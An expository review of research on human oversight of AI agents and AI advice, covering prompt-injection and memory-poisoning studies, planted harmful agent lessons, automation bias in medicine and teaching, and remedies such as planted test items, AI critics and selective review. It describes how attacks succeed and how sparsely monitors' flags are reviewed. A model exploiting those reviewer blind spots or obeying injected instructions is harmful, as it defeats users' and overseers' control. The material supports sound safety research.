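Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied whether people notice when an attacker has compromised the agent they are using. They gave each of 303 people three realistic tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate or replying to emails. In five of the nine scenarios, the attacker had compromised the agent through prompt injection, and in the other four by corrupting its memory or tools. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

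When the only protection was a notice at the start, only 8.6% of participants reported anything odd, and only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. The share who reported something odd was 20.0% with a constant reminder beside the agent's replies, and still only 25.0% with an alert that interrupted people when the agent's output was suspicious. Technical specialists did no better than other participants, apparently because they judged the quality of the agent's work without questioning how it was produced.

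These numbers should be read with caution. The paper describes three groups of about 100 people each, but its results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. One analysis also counts 85 participants, or 28%, as having noticed an attack. Every task contained an attack, so the paper can't show how many people would have called an honest agent's work unusual. The warnings may have made people more suspicious in general without making them better at spotting attacks. Noticing an attack is also easier than stopping it, since a person could accept the agent's work and still report a vague doubt afterwards. None of the noticing rates in the paper would therefore protect users well.

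As agents become more resistant to prompt injection, reviewers will see successful attacks less often. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, on average 0.09% of attacks succeeded against recent Claude models with no permission checks, and none succeeded in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded without checks and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review. Because successful attacks on the more resistant models are so rare, reviewers would be even more likely to miss them.

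### Why reviewers caught every harmful memory

Reviewers did far better in *VerificAgent* (Nguyen, Desai and colleagues, 2025). This Microsoft system operates Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and writes down lessons from each task to guide later ones. A harmful lesson could affect many future tasks, so people review the lessons before anyone uses the agent, and the system then freezes them.

To test this process, the researchers made 60 attempts to plant harmful lessons. Two automated filters stopped 47 of them. Human reviewers found and removed the other 13, including a rule that the agent should never ask permission before deleting old versions of files. By contrast, Anthropic's testers caught only 6 of 116.

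One difference is that each lesson was a sentence in plain English, while a shell command can be much harder to interpret. A rule against asking permission looks wrong even to someone who knows nothing about the task that produced it. The reviewers were also focused on checking lessons, with no coding task to finish and no agent waiting for an answer. They had relatively few items to read, and one decision covered all the agent's later uses of a lesson, while a programmer may have to answer similar prompts every day.

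In a separate study of ten sets of 50 lessons, a tool that highlighted suspicious phrases cut the average review time from 72 seconds per lesson to 8.4. Anthropic's testers may have spent at least that long on a prompt, so the important difference may be what people were trying to do in that time. The lesson study measured speed and did not show that faster reviewers were equally accurate.

The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a reviewer who catches 80% of harmful lessons would have about a one in 18 chance of catching 13 in a row. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many harmless lessons the reviewers also removed. The experiment did not vary the workload, the wording or the reviewers' other duties, so it cannot show which of these made the difference.

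Some of these advantages would disappear if the agent kept learning after people began using it. The researchers estimate that such an agent could produce thousands of new memories a day. At 8.4 seconds each, reviewing a thousand would take 2 hours and 20 minutes. The work would start to resemble the long runs of routine approvals in which Anthropic's testers did worst.

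## Randomised experiments with professionals and faulty AI advice

Anthropic's testers had no personal stake in the commands they approved, and few volunteers in the other experiments were trained to judge an agent's actions. Doctors and teachers are trained to make the judgements on which AI systems now advise them, so experiments with them show how much professional skill helps. Their task is much like reviewing an agent's actions, because an AI system that is usually right proposes an answer and they decide whether to accept it.

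However, an adviser gives one judgement about a case that the professional can examine directly, while an agent takes many steps, and an early mistake can affect all the later ones. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) expects such compounding errors to be harder to trace than a single wrong classification. A radiologist who rejects a suggestion can also rely on their own reading of the image, but a user who rejects a command the agent proposes may not know what it should do instead. Skilled reviewers who struggle with single pieces of advice are therefore unlikely to find agents easier to review.

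### An adviser that stops working

Schlicker and colleagues asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system gave a recommendation for each, but the researchers had edited the recommendations so that the system appeared to break down. The recommendations were correct for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third and none of the last. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

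Participants' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI, which was 90% accurate. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than participants did unaided. The unaided figures come from the half of participants who classified each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation. Their unaided accuracy did not change significantly during the session.

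In the last block, participants' accuracy is also the rate at which they detected wrong advice, because there were only two possible answers and the AI always gave the wrong one. They rejected 58% of its recommendations and followed 42%.

A person advised by a faulty AI can be more accurate than the AI but less accurate than they would be alone. In a hypothetical example, a physician classifies 75 of 100 recordings correctly without help, and the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the physician's. The physician switches to the AI's answer 30% of the time when the AI contradicts a correct answer, and 50% of the time when it corrects a wrong one.

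| AI's accuracy | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Physician's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.25 | 11.25 | 84% |
| 60% | 9 | 7.5 | 73.5% |
| 50% | 11.25 | 6.25 | 70% |
| 0% | 22.5 | 0 | 52.5% |

In the last three rows, the physician overrules enough bad advice to be more accurate than the AI, but still gets fewer answers right than they would without the advice. If the physician accepts and overrules advice at these rates, the AI has to be right more than about 64% of the time for its advice to help.

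### Stated reliability and self-doubt

After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline.

One reason may be that the researchers had told everyone the AI was 96% accurate in earlier testing. If the physician in the example believes that figure, they should expect to disagree with the AI on 27 recordings out of 100, and the AI should be right on 24 of those. It would then make sense to defer to the AI on any single recording. But an AI that is always wrong will contradict this physician on seven or eight recordings out of ten, instead of about three. The physician would have good reason to suspect the AI if they counted the disagreements, but might never suspect it if they judged each recording separately.

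Some participants seem to have doubted themselves instead. Among those who judged first, confidence in their own unaided answers fell during the session, though those answers did not become less accurate. This drop was significant by the third block, while trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led physicians to question their own judgement. Everyone heard the same figure, so the experiment cannot show how much difference it made.

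The AI's decline was also unusually steep and always followed the same order. A real fault might come and go or affect only some patients, which would make it harder to notice. The researchers therefore suggest that hospitals and developers monitor for malfunctions across many patients, since a physician who sees one case at a time can't easily spot a trend.

### Judging before seeing the advice

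Making people answer before they see the AI's recommendation is a form of cognitive forcing, designing a task so that people have to think instead of accepting a ready answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and asking doctors to name an alternative before they accept a diagnosis. The hope is that people who answer first will use the AI's answer to test their own instead of starting from it.

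Judging first did not help with the heart sounds. In the last block, participants who judged first got 52% of answers right, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing, while those who saw the recommendation first got 65%. The gap is little more than one recording per person, with 24 people in each group, and the groups did not differ over the whole session. The result is therefore good evidence that judging first failed to help here, but weak evidence that it did harm.

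Other experiments on cognitive forcing have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier research in which cognitive forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least for single decisions. It also cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased advice on those judgements.

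In the randomised experiment *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers who judged before seeing the AI's advice were clearly less likely to repeat a misleading recommendation. Those who saw misleading advice first did worse than a group with no AI. Each trainee chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, which may have given them something specific to compare with the AI's answer. A participant in the heart-sound experiment who had only labelled a sound "abnormal" had much less to compare. This might explain the different results, but no experiment has tested it by varying how much people must commit to before seeing the AI's advice.

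Judging first can also lower performance when the advice is good. In the trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 75% on diagnostic cases with conventional resources, 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The AI alone scored 87%, so following its advice usually helped.

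The most effective kinds of forcing also tend to frustrate people. A user who had to write down an expected command before every approval prompt would lose much of the benefit of delegating to an agent. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that regular unaided judgements might preserve professional skill over the long term, but their single session could not test this.

### Harsh marks and lenient marks

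People may also examine advice more closely when it errs in one direction than in the other. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek schoolteachers to review a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 for a pupil's work. Each teacher saw a list showing which of the pupil's five answers were right. Some saw four right answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposed mark was too harsh. Others saw only one, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposed mark was too lenient. The researchers also randomised whether teachers were told that the mark came from a colleague or an AI system.

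When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points away from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had proposed the harsh mark, and 1.6 points away if they thought an AI had. Teachers who left the proposed 5 unchanged would have been 3 points away, so both groups removed roughly half of the error. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics, subject and county, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.3 points, or 22%. The unadjusted increase was about 14%.

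With the lenient mark, the average distance was 1.9 points when the mark was labelled as a colleague's and 1.8 when it was labelled as an AI's, so the label made no detectable difference. This estimate is imprecise, and the AI label could plausibly have increased the distance by as much as 0.4 points. A combined analysis gives better evidence for the asymmetry, because the label had significantly different effects on harsh and lenient marks.

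It is less clear why harshness mattered. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers assume a strict AI is competent, and they attribute most of the effect to the AI's perceived ability. Yet teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both cases. They gave these ratings after marking, so they may have answered partly to justify decisions they had already made. On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade pupils, but this scepticism did not ensure that they caught its mistakes.

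Whether advice is labelled as coming from an AI may matter less than whether it is wrong. Sánchez describes an experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A company that replaces an agent's human reviewer with another source of confident advice could have the same problem.

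### Missed cancers and false alarms

In medical imaging, an AI can wrongly flag something harmless or fail to flag disease. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of mistake using a commercial AI product and ten experienced readers from Britain's national breast screening programme. The readers examined 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with it.

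The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. The typical reader found 71% of these cancers without AI, but only 39% with it. In another 14 cases, where the AI had flagged healthy tissue, the typical reader correctly cleared 21% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy case in which six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, but only two did when the AI had placed three false prompts on the images.

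The researchers conclude that readers may dismiss false prompts but trust the absence of one. A reader can check the place a false prompt marks, but has no such place to check when a prompt is missing. However, readers would also find fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms if they had become more reluctant to flag anything in the second round. Everyone did the round without AI first, so the study cannot fully separate the two explanations. If the researchers are right, users of an agent should find it easier to reject an unnecessary warning than to notice a danger the agent never mentions.

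False alarms from AI can mislead less experienced readers of medical scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI falsely reported one, the share of readings in which inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

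### How much expertise protects

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found that experience reduces radiologists' tendency to follow wrong AI advice but does not eliminate it. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

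| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These differences are large, but they do not show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done alone, because every mammogram came with a suggestion. The advice was also wrong far more often than a real product's would be, and no patient depended on the readings. The table shows that the three groups looked equally good when the advice was right, so a hospital that checked only those cases would not learn which of its radiologists could catch a mistake.

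In a more recent study, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Pesapane and colleagues found a smaller effect. They shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category. Radiologists followed the wrong rating in 36% of cases when they saw it before judging, and changed a correct answer to match it in 34% of cases when they judged first. The most experienced radiologists made mistakes less often than the least experienced, but each group had only two people.

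In the marking experiment, the AI label had a clear effect on teachers who rated their technological skills highly, but no clear effect on the others. The estimates for some subgroups overlap, so this does not show that confidence with technology makes people worse reviewers. It also gives no reason to expect that such confidence makes them better.

AI training does not guarantee protection against faulty advice either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's advice on three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted it, and those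 exposed to the errors scored significantly lower. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so it cannot show whether the training reduced the errors' effect.

Professionals may also lose skill once they start working with AI. Sánchez reports on a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% in the three months after. This decline is some of the most direct evidence for the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted, but the study was not an experiment, and changes in the mix of patients could account for some of the decline.

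### Biased advice with an explanation

In the marking and heart-sound experiments, nobody saw the AI's reasons. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians spot bad advice. The researchers gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients who were struggling to breathe, along with chest X-rays. An AI estimated how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or a chronic lung disease. For some cases the researchers used a deliberately biased model. One version tended to predict pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over.

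| AI's advice | Change in accuracy without an explanation | Change with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured from clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73%. The explanations were heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model. Malcom and Smith write in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that some heatmaps plainly showed the model relying on something irrelevant, such as low bone density. Even so, the small improvement from adding heatmaps to biased advice could easily be due to chance.

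Bad advice lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than good advice raised it. At least when they see no explanation, clinicians would be more accurate on average without the model if it were biased in more than about a fifth of cases, even if it were right in most.

Heatmaps looked much more effective in the study by Pesapane and colleagues, where they cut the share of wrong AI ratings that radiologists followed to about 18%. But the same six radiologists read the same 200 cases three times, always with the heatmaps in the last round, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Mammogram specialists may also interpret breast heatmaps better than general hospital clinicians interpret chest heatmaps. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people that suggest, more generally, that explanations reduce overreliance only when checking the AI's answer takes less effort than solving the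 problem alone.

### Comparing the pair with the better partner

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

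When people were better than the AI, combining the two beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same set-up for different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. People who are good at a task may also be better at judging when to overrule the AI.

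Most of these experiments took place before people commonly used generative AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that those published in 2022–23 showed no overall effect in either direction. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from the small share of experiments that tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some errors probably remain, but the result closely matches their earlier one.

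In a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), which Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on difficult cases, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A gap that large is not inevitable, since the clinicians in *From Tool to Teammate* came much closer to the AI's score.

These averages are not enough to decide whether a person should supervise an agent, because most of the experiments measured overall performance and so could not show whether people prevented the rare mistakes that matter most. A programmer may be well worth having if they stop an agent from deleting a live database, even if they make its code slightly worse.

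The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis included any feedback on whether answers were right. When people saw the AI's explanations without feedback, the human-AI pair did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, the pair did 0.30 standard deviations better, although that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no benefit. None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them could explain the contrast.

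### When the patients are real

Results from routine care are more encouraging than those from experiments with planted errors. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women in which AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method of having two people read each mammogram. AI support also reduced the reading workload by 44%. Readers may well have overlooked some cancers because the AI missed them, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, but AI-supported screening still found more overall.

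*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reports on 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya where clinicians used advice from a language model. Reviewers later judged that the model had given actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations. Of these recommendations, 67 (58%) ended up in the clinicians' final notes. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days, and its researchers attributed no serious harm to the model. Clinicians can evidently let much of an AI's bad advice through without a measurable rise in harm to patients, perhaps because most of it does not affect the outcome or because the good advice makes up for it. Mistakes by an agent that deletes files or sends money are more likely to cause harm, because they take effect as soon as someone approves them.

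## Tests of ways to make reviewers catch more

An organisation could try to help reviewers catch more by planting test items among the real ones, giving reviewers an AI critic, sending them only selected cases, or warning and training them. Researchers have tested all four, but mostly on people searching for letters, checking facts or reviewing code. Little of the evidence comes from people who review an agent's actions.

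### Planted test items

Airports have planted test items for years. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats appear more often and gives screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. The method also measures each screener's performance.

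In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planting targets also makes people better at finding real ones. Students looked for a rare letter among similar shapes, such as a T among misshapen Ls. In some blocks, the researchers added 50 displays that always contained a target, and usually circled it in red after the student answered. They compared performance only on the other displays. In the third of four experiments, planting raised the detection rate from 68.0% to 75.6%, and in the fourth from 68.7% to 74.4%, with no detectable increase in false alarms.

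The gain was limited to targets like the planted ones. When students searched for both T and O but only one of the letters was ever planted, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often and did not inspect more of the display, which may explain the result. If people who review agents' actions behave similarly, planted delete commands would help them notice other destructive commands but not an attempt to send a password to an outside server. An organisation would have to plant every kind of danger it wanted reviewers to catch, which it cannot do for attacks that nobody has thought of.

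Feedback seems to matter less than making targets common. In the fourth experiment, half the students got no feedback on planted displays, and planting helped them about as much as it helped the students who got feedback. The students with feedback found more targets overall (75.1% against 68.0%), but this gap did not depend significantly on whether the block contained planted displays, so they may have just been better at the task.

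Planting adds to the reviewer's work. Suppose 5 of an agent's 1,000 approval prompts are dangerous. Planting another 47 would raise the dangerous share to about 5% while adding less than 5% to the number of prompts. The organisation could also estimate the detection rate from far more than five answers. But nobody knows whether 5% would be enough to keep reviewers alert. In the fourth experiment, planting raised the share of displays with a target from 20% to 40%.

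Results from real screening work are less clear. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners detected more threats at airports using threat image projection than at airports without it, but the performance data are classified. In cancer screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

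Planted flaws can measure how well reviewers supervise agents, but they have not been proven to make reviewers better at it. Anthropic's testers each saw only one planted command, so that study could not show whether regular planting would have kept them alert. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose planting flaws, such as code with a hidden back door, in the work of AI companies' internal agents. Their employer, Apollo Research, has tested companies' automated checkers this way. The paper reports that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the staff who review what those checkers flag.

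*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends mixing known failures into the requests that overseers approve. For past cases with no known answer, it suggests comparing what overseers catch under their normal workload with what a review finds when it has enough time and resources.

Pistillo and colleagues warn that tests with planted prompts probably overstate everyday detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. The same effect could improve safety if reviewers know that any prompt might be planted and read all of them more carefully.

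### An AI critic

An AI critic is a model that reads a piece of work and points out possible faults. It might help with the hardest part of checking, which is knowing what to check for. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most people who missed a fault had never checked the relevant risk. A critic could suggest that the billing code mishandles refunds, and the person could then test it.

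In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models to criticise code. They found that the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also invented some. People working with a critic model caught about as many real bugs as the model alone but reported fewer invented ones, so the people mainly helped by filtering out false alarms.

A controlled experiment from the same year was less encouraging. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted faults in small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. They asked each developer to review three programs: one unaided, one starting from a ChatGPT review, and one starting from a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers had written this last review themselves but presented it as automatic.

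When developers started from ChatGPT's review, they reported more minor faults than when they worked unaided, but no more serious ones. They kept 89% of the faults ChatGPT had listed, which measures how readily they accepted its suggestions, not how many were wrong. Even the complete review saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

Both kinds of AI review also changed where people looked. Developers commented on many parts of a program when they worked unaided, but when they started from a review, they concentrated on the places it mentioned. If a critic overlooks a serious fault, its other comments may therefore draw the reviewer's attention away from that fault. The same problem may explain why the radiologists missed more cancers when an AI had not marked them.

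Critics have improved since then. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to current models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, so using several critics should help. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. This is worrying for supervision because agents often fail to mention an obstacle or an assumption.

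Litvak did not count false alarms, so a critic that objected to every sentence would be credited with finding all 100 errors. The benchmark also had no human reviewers, so it cannot show how many correct criticisms people would act on or how many false ones they would accept. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned randomised study of 50 students that would measure some of this. Each student will first review a paper alone, and then some will receive AI feedback while the rest continue unaided. The researchers will count how many major problems the students find and how many of their major concerns are mistaken.

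Developers who use automated code reviewers also have to deal with bad comments. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a company study of 4,335 proposed code changes. Developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained that others were wrong or irrelevant, and changes took longer on average to close.

Critics could be especially useful for reading agents' traces, which are often too long for people to follow. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a language model annotated 95 failed agent runs. According to its annotations, 72% of the traces contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the evidence. In one run, an agent looking for a colleague in a company chat renamed its own account after him, sent its question to someone else, and waited 81 turns for a reply.

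Finding such evidence after a failure is easier than picking it out while the agent is working. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent did. Each model had to identify the decision that the user should check, using only the record before the objection. Even with a tool that organised the evidence, the best model scored only 0.52 out of 1 for agreement with the reference answer. The models also did worse on longer records. Without the tool, three of them cited at least one relevant piece of evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest sessions but only 42% of the longest.

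Sun and colleagues also demonstrated their method on five research tasks. In one, the agent noticed that test data had leaked into its training data and reported the leak to the user. The researchers did not test whether the method helped people supervise agents better.

### Evidence or a verdict

How a critic presents its findings may matter as much as what it finds. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people who checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker searched the web, chose quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups and compared the groups' accuracy on 280 sentences that the fact-checker was unsure about.

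Of the nine forms of help, only showing the evidence without a conclusion significantly improved accuracy overall. People who saw only search results and quotations judged 79.3% of sentences correctly when the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0%, about the same as unaided people (61.5%). People who also saw the reasoning and verdict scored 86% when the fact-checker was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

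With nine comparisons, one could look successful by chance. In a later round, when people from the same pool had more practice, the evidence no longer helped. Showing them everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, made them less accurate than working unaided. An organisation that tests a critic on new reviewers may therefore have to test it again once they are experienced.

### Sending people only selected cases

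Few organisations can afford careful human review of everything an agent does, so they have to choose what people see. In a simple policy, the agent states how confident it is in each result, and a person reviews those below a threshold. The share of results that end up correct is

$$R = c\,a + (1 - c)\,h$$

where $c$ is the share accepted without review, $a$ is the agent's accuracy on that share, and $h$ is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. A good confidence signal raises $a$ by sending the agent's mistakes to the reviewer.

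In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied this policy to 16 agent systems that audited patient records to answer questions such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. They chose each system's threshold on 375 cases and tested it on another 375. A system passed if the lower limit of its estimated reliability was at least 76%.

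Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate alone, but Sonnet 5's confidence ratings were better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. Its rating for a randomly chosen right verdict would be higher than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. Sonnet 5 therefore passed with much less review. In the table, the accuracy of unreviewed cases and the last row are calculated from the formula, and the other figures come from the paper.

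| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without any review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Cases sent to a reviewer | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Correct among unreviewed cases | 84% | 78% |
| Correct overall if reviewers are right 90% of the time | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Correct overall if reviewers are right 70% of the time | 80% | 75% |

Both systems ended up well above the 76% target, so review rates lower than these two could have reached it. They overshot because the researchers had added a safety margin and because a system that uses only a few confidence levels has only a few possible thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five levels and passed only by sending every case to a reviewer.

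The biggest weakness is that no human reviewers took part. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. They calculate that, with the same thresholds, Sonnet 5 would still pass if reviewers were right at least 68% of the time, and GPT-5.4 would pass if they were right at least 81% of the time. The 90% assumption is optimistic if the cases that confuse the agent are also hard for people.

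Jain and colleagues measured how much real reviewers added to their AI fact-checker. Across 1,918 sentences, the AI was right on 87.7% and a majority vote of the human raters was right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences (15%) the AI was least sure about, the AI was right on 60.5% and the human majority on 71.3%. Using the human answers for those alone corrected a net 30 sentences and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, even though the raters were less accurate than the AI overall. However, the researchers chose the confidence threshold for using human answers from among those that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

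Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the raters also saw the AI's evidence. Some of that increase may come from practice, because the researchers compared these raters with people from the first round. In a later round, unaided raters reached 90.3% under the same arrangement.

Selection should also make problems more common among the items a reviewer sees. The AI was wrong about 12% of all the sentences but 40% of the selected ones. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, however, selection did not make people more discerning. Those who saw only the actions that a model had escalated approved no less of the overreach than those who decided on every action.

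The main objection to selective review is that people never see the agent's confident mistakes. With Sonnet 5, about 11% of all audits were wrong and went through without review. An agent's stated confidence is also a poor safeguard against prompt injection, since a compromised agent may be certain that it should follow the attacker's instructions. A separate checker would then have to choose which cases people review.

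AI companies already select very few flagged records for human review. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week on its most-used internal platform, and that people review about 50 of them. At that rate, staff would need almost two years to review 5,000 flags from a single incident, although they could presumably work faster in an emergency.

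### Warnings and training

Warnings are the easiest remedy to apply. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to diagnose a fictitious disease from pictures of cells, with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Diagnosis followed a simple rule, for example that a sample was diseased if it contained more dark cells than light ones.

In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and another that it was right 80% of the time. The two statements are equivalent, but the group that heard about errors followed fewer wrong recommendations and was less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes later when working without it. By the same logic, the physicians who judged heart sounds might have been more critical if the researchers had described the AI as wrong 4% of the time instead of 96% accurate.

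A second experiment found that a general warning about AI errors and bias also reduced how much people copied the AI's mistakes. But in the third experiment, warned people who used the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone.

The task favoured warnings because people could do it well on their own and lost little by ignoring the AI. When an agent is usually right and its users could not easily do the work themselves, a warning that makes them more suspicious of everything could lead them to reject good output. The alerts that Li and colleagues tested may have had this effect, but their study could not measure it because it included no honest agents.

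People can also ignore warnings. Jain and colleagues warned their raters in several places on the screen that the AI's summary and evidence might be misleading and its verdict might be wrong. Raters who saw both the verdict and the reasoning still relied on the AI too much. Every group with AI help saw such warnings, so the overreliance might have been worse without them.

There is less evidence on training. The trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan had no untrained group for comparison. In the study by Jain and colleagues, unaided raters' average accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last, which suggests that practice at the task may help more than advice about AI. But the researchers did not assign some people to practise and others not to, and weaker raters may have dropped out.

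### Second reviewers, accountability and rotation

A second reviewer helps only if the two people miss different things. In the first round of the fact-checking study, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among five or six of them was right 80.6% of the time, a gain of 5.5 percentage points for at least five times the labour. If five raters' mistakes had been unrelated, the majority would have been right about 90% of the time, so the raters must often have made the same mistakes.

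Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second searcher reduced the rise in misses that occurs when targets are rare, and another in which a second searcher did not. Two people who approve the same prompt might also each rely on the other to read it. Nobody appears to have tested this with agents.

The closest test of accountability comes from the same research on visual search. Filming people while they searched improved detection overall, but they still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Being filmed apparently made them try harder but didn't change what they expected to find.

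Other plausible remedies did worse. Showing people which parts of the screen they had not looked at did not change how often they missed targets. Making them wait before answering did not remove the rare-target effect, so a compulsory pause before the "allow" button becomes active may achieve little. A pause after approval, during which people can change their minds, has better support from earlier experiments.

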